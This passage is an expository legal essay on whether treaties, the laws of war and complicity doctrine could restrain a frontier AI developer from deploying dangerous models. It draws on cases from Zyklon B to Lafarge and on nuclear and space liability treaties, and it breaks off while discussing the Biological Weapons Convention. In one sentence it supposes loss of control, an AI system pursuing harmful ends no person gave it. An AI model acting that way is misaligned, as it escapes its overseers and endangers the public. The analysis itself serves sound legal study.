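# Whether international humanitarian and treaty law can constrain a developer's deployment of dangerous AI

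## How an international rule can reach a company

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. One branch, international humanitarian law (also called the laws of war), limits how armed forces may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Governments wrote nearly all of these rules for governments, but since the 1960s people have also relied on them in lawsuits over nuclear weapons, herbicides, missiles, a particle collider and greenhouse gas emissions.

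Anyone who fears a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, can now make the same arguments. The question is whether a treaty or the laws of war could stop such a company from deploying a dangerous model, one that could help a user make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid.

Deployment here means putting a model to use. A company deploys a model when it sells access through an app, publishes the model's files for anyone to download, or runs the model only inside the company to write software or do research. Internal use counts because a model can cause harm even if it has no customers. It also matters legally, because a rule about selling or exporting a product may not cover a model used only internally.

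### Where international law comes from

The sources of international law are usually listed by reference to Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. Under that article, the judges apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law. They also use earlier judgments and scholars' writings to work out what a rule is, but these do not create rules.

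Treaties are the simplest of these. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, and companies cannot join.

Customary international law, which has no founding text, consists of rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, require separate proof of the practice and of its acceptance as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. States must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit or courtesy. Proof can come from diplomatic letters, statutes, court decisions and sometimes a state's silence, if the state could have objected and the circumstances called for it.

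Under those conclusions, only the conduct of states, and in some cases of international organisations, can build a customary rule. Even if every frontier developer spent twenty years testing its models for dangerous abilities before release, that alone would not create a customary duty to test. Governments would have to start demanding the tests as a matter of law. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is also exempt from it for as long as it keeps objecting. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) records a stronger claim by the United States, that custom on nuclear weapons could not form over the objection of the nuclear states, whose interests it most affected. A government that is home to frontier developers could make a similar claim about AI.

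General principles of law mainly fill gaps that treaties and custom leave open, although they do not rank below either. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) divides them into two kinds. Some come from national law. To identify one, a lawyer compares legal systems across the regions of the world, finds a principle common to them, and checks that it fits the international system. The duty to repair the harm done by a wrongful act is an example. Others may form within the international system, if the community of nations recognises them as intrinsic to that system. This second kind is contested, and at least one member of the Commission has urged greater caution about it. The Commission ran short of time in 2025 and postponed final adoption of the text to its 2026 session.

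All three sources grew out of relations between states. Article 34 of the World Court's statute likewise allows only states to be parties to a case, so nobody can sue a company there.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether companies owe duties under international law. John Ruggie, who drafted the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, held that multinational companies "barely exist under international law" and that it places duties only on states. Traoré and Cirimwami (2024), in *Environmental obligations of business entities during armed conflicts*, disagree. They point out that international law already gives companies rights, which investors enforce against governments in arbitration, and they see no reason why it should not also give companies duties. They also argue that if a court can hold a company responsible for breaking an international rule, the company must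 have had a duty to obey it. They concede that such cases have mostly come before national courts, but argue that the duty still comes from international law.

That answer is sound in theory, but it gives less help to someone trying to stop a particular deployment. That person needs a court with power over the company, and it will nearly always be a national court, limited to what its own law permits. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* takes the more cautious position that international law is neutral about technology, and so already covers AI, but applies unevenly: states answer to treaties, custom and general principles, individuals must not commit international crimes, and companies have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights.

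### The laws of war and where they stop

The core treaties of humanitarian law are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 extend them, and separate treaties ban or restrict particular weapons, among them poison gas, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this law, sets out the main rules in a fact sheet, the ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law?*

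Distinction is the most basic of them. Fighters must tell civilians and civilian property apart from combatants and military objectives, and may aim attacks only at the latter. Attacks that strike both indiscriminately are also unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients when a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity. A related duty of precaution requires commanders to verify targets and, where they can, to warn civilians. The law also forbids weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury that serves no military purpose, and this rule protects soldiers as well as civilians.

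The Martens clause covers cases where no treaty mentions a particular weapon. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to get around a deadlock. According to Ticehurst, the large military powers wanted freedom to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, while smaller states wanted those civilians to count as lawful combatants. The clause declared that where the treaty had no rule, people would remain protected by international law as it results from established usage, "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". It did not directly settle the status of civilians who took up arms. States have repeated the clause in later treaties, and in 1977 they moved it from the preamble into the body of the first Additional Protocol. The ICRC regards it as a customary rule in its own right.

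The legal effect of the Martens Clause is unsettled. On the narrowest reading that Ticehurst collects, it only confirms that customary law still applies after states sign a treaty. On a middle reading, it means that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it. The widest reading makes humanity and public conscience independent tests, so a court could condemn a weapon that neither treaty nor custom forbids. Ticehurst favours a generous reading, partly because weapons develop faster than treaties and partly because strong military powers can block both treaties and custom. The British scholar Christopher Greenwood objected that "the public conscience" is too vague to support a separate rule of law, and the World Court relied on the clause in 1996 without choosing between the readings. Even the widest reading concerns only people caught up in armed conflict.

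Almost all of humanitarian law applies only when an armed conflict or an occupation exists in fact, whoever started it and whatever they call it. Between states, a resort to armed force is enough. Inside one state, the violence must reach a certain intensity and the armed groups must have a certain degree of organisation, so riots and isolated attacks do not qualify. A few duties also apply in peacetime, all of them to states. States must pass the necessary laws and teach the rules to their forces and the public. They must also review new weapons before using them, as *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) explains.

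International humanitarian law can apply to a private company during a war, though the legal basis is less clear. The law refers mainly to the "parties" to a conflict, and Traoré and Cirimwami accept that a company is rarely a party unless it does the fighting, as a private military firm may. The ICRC uses a looser test and holds that the law binds everyone whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly asked whether the war had shaped the act in question. Under that approach, the law binds a firm that plunders a mine behind the front line but is unlikely to affect a bakery that keeps selling bread in the same town.

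International humanitarian law does not cover an ordinary commercial release of an AI model, because a developer that sells a chatbot to offices and households in peacetime takes no part in an armed conflict. If a lone criminal uses the chatbot to kill people outside an armed conflict, the killing falls under criminal law, not the Geneva Conventions. Humanitarian law can apply if the developer supplies a model to an army at war.

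### Four routes from the rule to the company

International rules reach companies by at least four routes, which differ in who must act and what a claimant has to prove.

Direct criminal liability is the shortest route. International law itself makes some acts crimes, including war crimes, and a businessman who commits one or knowingly helps with one can go to prison. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. This route requires a crime and usually a guilty state of mind, and it tends to run through national courts. The ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024) warns that staff, managers and, in some legal systems, the company itself can be held liable, and that liability arises far more often under national law than directly under international law.

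An implementing law is a national statute that turns a treaty duty into a rule for people and companies. For example, the Geneva Conventions oblige states to protect the red cross emblem, so Britain passed a statute that makes it an offence for a shop or toy maker to print the emblem on its goods without permission. The statute alone binds the company, whether or not it knows the treaty exists. This is the most dependable of the four routes, but legislators control it entirely. A claimant has no statute to invoke if a treaty does not cover the dangerous activity or parliament has passed nothing.

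An international rule can reach a company through the government, since international law may require a state to control what private parties do on its territory. Under the duty of prevention, a state must use due diligence to stop activities there from seriously harming other states. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in the United States. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and set controls on how the smelter could operate. The company was restrained only because the United States took up the complaint and Canada agreed to arbitrate. The ICRC notes that humanitarian law similarly requires states to make sure that businesses under their authority respect it.

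The standard of care in civil law is the least direct route. When someone sues a company for carelessness, the judge has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and may look to international rules for guidance even though they do not bind the company. In 2021 a Dutch court interpreted the general duty of care in Dutch law in light of human rights standards and the Paris Agreement on climate change, which companies cannot join, and ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by a fixed percentage. An appeal court struck down the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell owed some duty. Claimants have a great advantage here because they do not have to show that a treaty binds the company, but the treaty is only one consideration among several, and the judge may give it little weight.

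### Treaties in national courts

Most of these routes end in a national court, so much depends on whether that court will apply a treaty, which varies by country. In Britain, which lawyers call dualist, a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights until Parliament passes a statute. The Netherlands is closer to the opposite, monist model. Its constitution lets judges apply a treaty provision directly if it is of a kind that can bind everyone, and set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with such a provision.

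The United States Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but the courts have held since 1829 that they can apply only some treaties, called self-executing treaties, without an implementing law. Other treaties still bind the United States towards foreign governments, but American courts cannot enforce them without one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how this can affect a claimant. In 1993 police in Houston arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, for the murder of two teenage girls. They did not tell him that he could ask to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified in 1969. A Texas jury convicted him, and he did not raise the treaty until after he lost his appeal, which was too late under the state's procedural rules.

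Mexico then sued the United States at the World Court. In 2004 the judges held that the United States had broken the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and that each should have his conviction and sentence reviewed regardless of state rules about late claims. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Texas court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three.

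Nobody in the case denied that the World Court's judgment bound the United States internationally, but the parties disputed whether it bound a judge in Texas. Chief Justice Roberts based his answer on the wording of the treaties. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions, which Roberts read as a promise of future action by the political branches of government, not an order to judges. He found support in the Charter's remedy when a state disobeys, which is for the injured state to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín's lawyers also could not name any country that treated World Court judgments as binding in its own courts. The President could not make the judgment binding on Texas courts either, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is a job for Congress. Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented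 and would have treated the judgment as enforceable law.

Medellín had a treaty in force, a World Court ruling that named him and the President's support, but a Texas judge was not obliged to apply any of them, and Texas executed him that August.

For claims against companies, a footnote in the Medellín opinion may matter more than the holding. The U.S. Supreme Court noted there that even a self-executing treaty is presumed not to give private people a right to sue. Anyone invoking a treaty against an American frontier developer would therefore have to show that the treaty operates without legislation, lets private people sue, and governs the conduct of companies as well as governments. Medellín did not have to show the last of these because his complaint was against public officials. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute.

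### Getting a judge to act

A claimant with a usable rule still has to persuade a court to hear the case. Standing is the requirement that a claimant have a personal stake in it. In American federal courts, the claimant must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling would remedy. A fear shared by the whole population is usually not enough, which is a problem for a case about an AI disaster that has not happened yet. Other legal systems are less strict. Dutch law, for instance, lets an association sue on behalf of a public interest, subject to conditions.

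Justiciability is whether a question is for judges to decide rather than governments or legislatures. The most relevant American version is the political question doctrine, under which federal judges decline to decide a matter if the Constitution gives it to Congress or the President, or if they can find no workable legal standard. The doctrine usually comes up in cases about foreign policy and the choice of weapons, and it sometimes also protects a company that acts on a government's behalf.

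Most successful civil suits end in damages, which is money for harm already done. A person who wants to prevent a deployment needs an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. American judges can grant one provisionally before trial, but the claimant must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the hardship to the defendant and the public interest. If a developer plans to let anyone download a model's files, the order has to come before publication, because a court cannot retrieve all the copies afterward.

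An injunction from a more favorable foreign court may not help much. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court cited the general rule that American courts need not enforce foreign injunctions against private parties, as opposed to orders to pay money. A Dutch injunction against a Californian developer could restrict its business in the Netherlands, but the claimant would normally need an order from an American court to stop the model from running in California.

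## Suppliers prosecuted for complicity in war crimes, 1946 to 2026

Suppliers seldom commit war crimes themselves, so prosecutors rely on complicity, which is criminal responsibility for helping someone else commit a crime. Since 1946, courts have convicted sellers of poison gas and of the chemicals used to make it. In nearly every case, the two sides disputed what the seller knew about the customer.

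### Zyklon B

In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch to death. His pest-control firm, Tesch and Stabenow, was the sole agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a form of prussic acid that fumigators used against lice. The firm also trained soldiers and SS men to handle the gas, which another company made and shipped straight to the customer. Tesch stood trial with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge was that they had supplied gas for killing Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

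*The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, records the judge advocate's legal advice to the military judges. To convict, the judges had to be sure that Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. The defence mainly disputed that the accused knew this.

A former bookkeeper testified that he had found a travel report in the firm's files in which Tesch described meeting army leaders who wanted to kill Jews with prussic acid. According to the bookkeeper, Tesch wrote that he had proposed the method he used on vermin and offered to train the SS in it. A stenographer recalled Tesch telling her in 1942 that the gas was killing people. Tesch denied all of it, and the prosecutor conceded that the SS had worked in such secrecy that Tesch had little direct knowledge.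 The judge advocate thought the real strength of the case was the inference that a man like Tesch must have known everything about his own business, including the deliveries to Auschwitz, which the prosecution put at nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

No document or conversation incriminated Weinbacher. He earned a commission on profits and ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year. His lawyer argued that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the sales figures would not have alerted him. The court convicted both men, and the British authorities hanged them.

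Drosihn was acquitted. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the shipments, no amount of knowledge made him guilty.

Tesch's lawyer also argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime unless the seller supplied it specifically for killing. The convictions imply that the court disagreed, but it gave no written reasons, so the case is a poor guide to exactly how much knowledge a conviction requires. It is much better authority for the Commission's broader conclusion that the laws of war apply to any civilian "in a position to assist in their violation", including one whose only involvement is a commercial sale.

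### The IG Farben acquittals

American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 managers of the chemical combine IG Farben in 1947 and 1948. The combine owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the firm that supplied Zyklon B to the camps, and three of the defendants, Mann, Hoerlein and Wurster, sat on Degesch's supervisory board. Prosecutors proved that the camps had received large quantities of the gas for extermination.

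Prosecutors could not prove that the three board members knew how customers used Degesch's products. The judges found that the three had no significant knowledge of this and no persuasive influence on how Degesch was run, according to the judgment reprinted in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*. The board had met infrequently. Thirteen of the 23 IG Farben managers on trial went to prison, but for plunder and slave labour. Their sentences ranged from eighteen months to eight years, and the historian Lindner notes that the longest went to those directly involved in building IG Farben's factory at Auschwitz.

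The evidence of knowledge alone can't easily explain why Weinbacher was executed and the IG Farben men were acquitted, since neither prosecution had a document showing that the defendants knew. The best explanation is probably how close each man was to the sales. Weinbacher handled orders and could stop them, while the IG Farben men sat on the board of a partly owned company. A prosecutor can therefore infer knowledge from a person's job, but may not be able to infer it from a shareholding or a board seat.

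### Mustard gas for Iraq

The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Saddam Hussein's government through companies in several countries. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and textile dyeing, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in a single chemical step. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians, and against its own Kurdish population. A chemical attack on the town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians.

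The quantity of chemicals Van Anraat sold was important evidence against him. The Hague appeal court found that he had supplied at least 38 per cent of the thiodiglycol Iraq received between 1980 and 1988, according to the findings reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Other suppliers had stopped by 1984, but he went on to deliver at least another 1,116 tons, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely. Because of that dependence, the judges could connect his sales to particular gas attacks in 1987 and 1988. They did not have to find that his supplies were indispensable, because under Dutch case law help can amount to complicity if it makes the crime easier.

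The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* summarises the appeal court's reasoning about van Anraat's state of mind. He knew that his chemical became mustard gas, and that Iraq, the buyer, was in a long war and had already used such gas. The court reasoned that he therefore knew Iraq would use the gas again in the ordinary course of events. It made no difference that he was after money and did not share the regime's aims.

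Prosecutors also charged Van Anraat with complicity in genocide, but the trial and appeal courts both acquitted him of it. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a supplier can know that a customer will gas people without knowing of that intent. The trial court found that prosecutors had not proved he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurds as a people. Van der Wilt (2008), in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, points out that the appeal court reasoned differently. Some international tribunals have required that an accomplice to genocide know of the killers' genocidal intent, while Dutch law requires only that the accomplice knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the result. The appeal judges declined to choose between the two standards because the evidence did not meet even the lower one.

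The trial court sentenced him to fifteen years in 2005, and the appeal court raised the sentence to seventeen in 2007. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken so long, as JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reported.

Van Anraat argued that the statute was too vague because it punished violations of "the laws and customs of war" without listing them. The Supreme Court accepted that some vagueness was inevitable but held that the statute was clear enough for him to adjust his conduct. It also held that Dutch courts could try these crimes even though the Netherlands had no part in the war. The European Court of Human Rights then rejected his challenge. The prohibition came from international law, chiefly the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, and Dutch law provided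 the court and the penalty.

The appeal judges said they set a long sentence partly to warn other traders and companies that, without "increased vigilance" about weapons and the raw materials for them, they could become involved in the gravest crimes. The judges did not say that carelessness was itself a crime.

### Lafarge and the surveillance sellers

Unlike the Dutch case against a single trader, the French cases are against companies as well as their managers. The cement maker Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war, and its local subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State, for safe passage and supplies. In 2018 investigating judges placed the company under formal investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity, which are acts such as murder or enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A Paris appeal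 court threw out that charge in 2019, reasoning that Lafarge had paid to keep a factory open and did not intend to associate itself with Islamic State's atrocities.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, restored the charge. Its *Decision* (2021) contains perhaps the clearest statement of the knowledge test by any court dealing with a company. An accomplice need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. It is enough to know that the main perpetrators are committing or will commit a crime against humanity, and to give help that makes the crime easier. A commercial aim is only a motive and does not bear on intent. The judges added that the rule covers companies as well as people, and that a stricter test would leave unpunished the many acts of assistance that make such crimes possible.

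The judges held that knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation "whose purpose is purely criminal" is enough for complicity. They did not have to decide whether the same is true when a customer has both lawful and unlawful purposes, as most customers do. They were also deciding only whether the investigation could continue on that charge, not whether anyone was guilty.

On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge on different charges, finding it guilty of financing terrorism and breaching sanctions by paying nearly 5.6 million euros to three armed groups in 2013 and 2014. The court imposed the maximum fine for the financing offence, 1.125 million euros, and a further 4.57 million for the sanctions offence, to be shared with four former executives. It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison, and he was jailed immediately. *Tough verdict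 against cement group Lafarge* (2026), a report on the site Justice Info, said this was the first time a company itself had been convicted of financing terrorism. Lawyers for Lafont and another executive announced appeals, and the investigation into crimes against humanity was still open.

Kiefer and Lavite (2026), two lawyers from organisations that helped bring the case, report in *An unprecedented verdict* that the court treated awareness of what the groups were doing as sufficient proof of intent. The court also found that Lafarge, the parent company, could be held responsible for its Syrian subsidiary because it controlled the subsidiary's money and main decisions. However, the court awarded the former Syrian employees no compensation because it considered that individuals cannot be victims of terrorist financing.

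The French cases closest to AI concern surveillance technology and torture. In 2007 the company Amesys agreed to sell Libya's government equipment for intercepting and analysing communications. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2011. Documents from Libya's security services that surfaced in 2016 reportedly showed that the regime had used the equipment to track, arrest and torture opponents. Investigating judges charged the company and four of its staff with complicity in torture in 2021. In 2022 a Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company and two executives but dropped those against two employees. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* still listed the case as under investigation in April 2025.

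In a parallel case over the sale of a system called Cerebro to Egypt, the appeal court quashed the charges against managers of Nexa Technologies in December 2022, though VOA Africa reported that it left the investigation open. Neither case has gone to trial, so the French courts have yet to decide whether a seller of general surveillance tools knows enough about a government's torture to be complicit in it.

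### Knowledge or purpose

Lawyers call this form of complicity aiding and abetting. Sluiter and Yau's *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* divides it into an act of assistance that contributed to the crime and a required degree of intent or knowledge. Courts broadly agree about the act but not about what intent or knowledge is required.

Under customary international law, as the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied it, the prosecution has to establish the following:

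1. Someone else committed an international crime.
2. The accused gave help that had a substantial effect on it.
3. The accused knew that the help would assist the crime, and knew its essential features, including the perpetrator's state of mind.

The accused need not want the crime to happen. The Yugoslav tribunal's knowledge requirement was met if the accused was aware that the perpetrator would probably commit one of several crimes, and the perpetrator then committed one of them.

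The statute of the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, is worded differently. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. On a strict reading, the accomplice must want to make the crime easier, so a trader who wants only to be paid is not guilty. Some scholars favour a looser reading, under which a person who deliberately supplies the means and knows what will follow has the necessary purpose. In 2016 the court's trial judges, in a case about bribed witnesses, held that knowledge alone was not enough.

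The difference matters to merchants such as Van Anraat, who sold for profit and might have been acquitted under the strict reading. That reading protects ordinary trade, since many sellers know that some of their goods will be misused. The Court of Cassation answered that mass crimes depend on people who help without sharing the aim. American judges have disagreed over which reading to apply in civil suits.

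Prosecutors can avoid the problem by using Article 25(3)(d) of the statute if the criminals are a group acting with a common purpose. A person who intentionally contributes to the group's crime is then liable if he knows that the group intends to commit it.

The International Criminal Court cannot try a company, because Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits its jurisdiction to human beings. France proposed including companies during the 1998 negotiations, but the delegates could not agree, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own laws. The court could try a developer's chief executive, but it could not fine the developer or order it to withdraw a model. It can also normally act only on crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. The United States is not a member, so an American executive would risk prosecution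 mainly over crimes that users committed in member states.

### A general-purpose AI model

To apply these precedents to a frontier developer, a prosecutor would first have to show that a user committed a war crime, a crime against humanity or genocide. Murder with a home-made pathogen in peacetime is not a war crime, and it is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide can occur in peacetime, but the user must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and van Anraat's acquittal on that charge shows how hard it is to prove that a supplier knew of such intent. An international prosecutor would therefore have no case over many of the disasters that people fear from AI misuse.

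If a militia used a model to plan poison gas attacks on villages, the developer's help could count as complicity even though the developer sold no gas. The Dutch criminal code that the courts applied to van Anraat covers anyone who deliberately provides the "means or information" for a crime, and a model's instructions are information. The help does not have to be indispensable. Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have managed without him, and this did not reduce his sentence. A developer could similarly argue that the militia could have found the same chemistry in a textbook or used a competitor's model, which would matter if the developer's model had added almost nothing.

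The case would probably fail on knowledge. Tesch, van Anraat and Lafarge each dealt with an identified customer whose conduct they could learn about. A developer that sells access to the public may be certain that some users will do terrible things without knowing which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this statistical certainty counts as knowledge, because the Yugoslav tribunal accepted awareness that a crime would probably be committed. But the tribunal was dealing with people who helped particular perpetrators. If general awareness were enough, every telephone company and mapmaker would be an accomplice to the wars in which fighters used its products. The developer would be even harder to convict under the purpose test.

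The legal position changes once the developer learns who the user is. If its staff review the militia's requests, understand them and leave the account open because it pays well, their situation is close to van Anraat's after 1984. A developer that contracts with an army at war may also have the required knowledge, since it knows the customer and roughly what the model is for.

This gives developers an incentive not to monitor their users closely, because monitoring makes them more likely to acquire guilty knowledge. But courts can infer knowledge from a person's position, as the British court did with Weinbacher, and under the Dutch standard a person who sees a reasonable chance of the crime and accepts it can be guilty without being sure. A developer that monitors a user and then closes the account is also in a far better position than one that never checks.

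A developer is harder to prosecute if it publishes a model's files for anyone to download, because an accomplice must have the guilty knowledge while giving the help. If the developer first learns of the militia a year after publication, it has already given its help and has no supply left to cut off. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that prosecutors would look first at a company's executives, who can refuse a customer or halt a release, and then at engineers who know about the danger but lack that power.

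In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) argues that a developer of military AI can shape an unlawful attack through its design choices, training data and built-in limits, and that courts should consider this when they interpret control, knowledge and foreseeability. She thinks existing doctrines are adequate if judges apply them more precisely. That seems plausible for a model designed to select targets. For a general-purpose model, foreseeability is a much weaker basis for complicity, because a developer can foresee a harm without knowing of a crime or intending to help with one. Foreseeability belongs mainly to the civil law of negligence. Safety tests raise the same problem. If a test shows that a model can explain how to make nerve gas, it proves that the developer knew about the ability, but not that it knew of anyone planning to use it for a crime.

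A risk of future misuse, however large, does not make a developer complicit, because an accomplice's guilt depends on someone else committing or attempting a crime. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues harmful ends that no person gave it, fits complicity even less well. The system is not a person who can commit a crime, and there may be no human perpetrator for the developer to have helped. Prosecutors could still consider whether the developer's managers had themselves committed a crime under national law, such as manslaughter through gross negligence.

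Criminal law can punish conduct even if no harm follows, as it does with terrorist financing. In the Lafarge case, the Court of Cassation explained that the French offence is complete once a person provides money knowing that a terrorist organisation intends to use it for an attack, whether or not the attack takes place. France's parliament created that offence separately from the ordinary rules on accomplices. A parliament could likewise make it a crime to release a model that fails a set safety test, even without a victim or a guilty user, but prosecutors cannot achieve that result through the rules on complicity.

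## Treaties that bind companies through national law, 1960 to 2026

The terrorist-financing offence used against Lafarge originates in a 1999 UN convention that obliges states to criminalise such payments. France did so in 2001, and its statute applied to Lafarge even though the convention did not. Governments have used treaties to constrain private firms since at least 1960. Some of these treaties make the operator of a dangerous plant pay for accidents, and some hold a government responsible for what its companies do. Others oblige governments to criminalise certain conduct or to refuse export licences.

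### Nuclear power stations

In the late 1950s, companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but insurers had almost no accident record to price the risk from. Under ordinary negligence law, people harmed by an accident would struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside a reactor, perhaps in another country, and a firm that had supplied one valve might face ruin. Western European governments agreed on the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar rules to the rest of the world.

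Both conventions make a single company, the operator of the installation, liable for nuclear damage, and victims cannot sue the reactor's designer or suppliers. Liability is strict, meaning the operator must pay even if it took all reasonable care. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss, and the operator is not liable if a war caused the accident. The operator must carry insurance or an equivalent, and all claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

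In return, operators' liability was capped. The Paris Convention set the cap at 15 million units of account, each then worth one US dollar, and let governments lower it to 5 million. The Vienna Convention also allowed a cap of $5 million. Claims normally expired after ten years, although radiation can cause cancer much later. Governments later raised the amounts, and since 2022 the amended Paris Convention has required cover of at least €700 million for a power reactor.

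These rules work in a national court because they set out who owes what to whom in terms a judge can apply to a company. German law applies the Paris Convention's liability rules directly, while Britain wrote them into a statute in 1965. Their weakness is that countries can choose not to join. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so foreign farmers whose produce the fallout contaminated had no claim under either.

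A similar convention for AI would spare victims the hardest part of a negligence suit, which is proving what a careful developer would have done. Compulsory insurance might also delay some deployments, because insurers assess a risk before they agree to cover it. But a nuclear plant has one operator, whereas a model may pass from its developer to a cloud company and then to a business that builds an app on it. Negotiators would have to choose which of them pays. If the developer publishes the model's files, thousands of other people may run copies without insurance.

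The liability cap is poorly suited to the worst AI disasters because a developer would know in advance the most it could lose. The negotiators of the 1960 Paris Convention accepted that trade-off because they wanted nuclear power to go ahead, an aim they stated in the preamble. The convention provides compensation for victims, but other laws govern whether a reactor may start.

### Private satellites

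The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers the authorization of private activities as well as compensation for damage. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States, where the telephone company AT&T had just built a communications satellite, refused. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state bears "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

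When a company causes harm, a state is normally responsible only for breaking a duty of its own, such as the duty of prevention. But under the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own. The Liability Convention of 1972 also makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground, even if no one was careless. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site.

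Canada brought the best-known claim under these treaties. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canadian and American teams searched for months. The operation cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, and it claimed only the extra expense, about 6 million. The debris had injured nobody and broken very little, so Canada argued that radioactive fragments lying on its land were themselves damage to property. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars in full settlement, without admitting liability.

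No tribunal decided whether clean-up costs count as damage, because the two governments settled. Cosmos 954 also belonged to the Soviet state, so the claim did not test what Article VI adds for private companies. It does show that, under the liability treaty, one government can claim compensation from another without proving fault. If a company had owned the satellite, Canada could still have claimed compensation from the launching state.

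The prospect of such bills gives governments a reason to control their companies. The United States has required licences for private launches since 1984. Launch companies must also insure against third-party claims up to a limit, above which the government may pay if Congress approves the money.

Licensing does not always stop a company before it acts. In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies put four very small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission because it doubted that they could be tracked. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the matter, and the satellites stayed in orbit.

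Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is probably the best existing template for people who want governments to license frontier AI. A similar article on AI would oblige the developer's home state to approve a model before deployment and supervise it afterwards, and could cover models that the developer runs only internally. An injured state would not have to prove that the home government had been careless. But no treaty in force makes states answerable for AI companies in this way. States also agreed to the Outer Space Treaty when two governments controlled nearly all launches and each wanted limits on the other.

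### Weapons treaties that require new crimes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons. Article IV requires each member state to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" those activities on its territory and anywhere under its control. Governments choose the measures, and some took a long time to adopt them. The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but passed its implementing law only in 1990.

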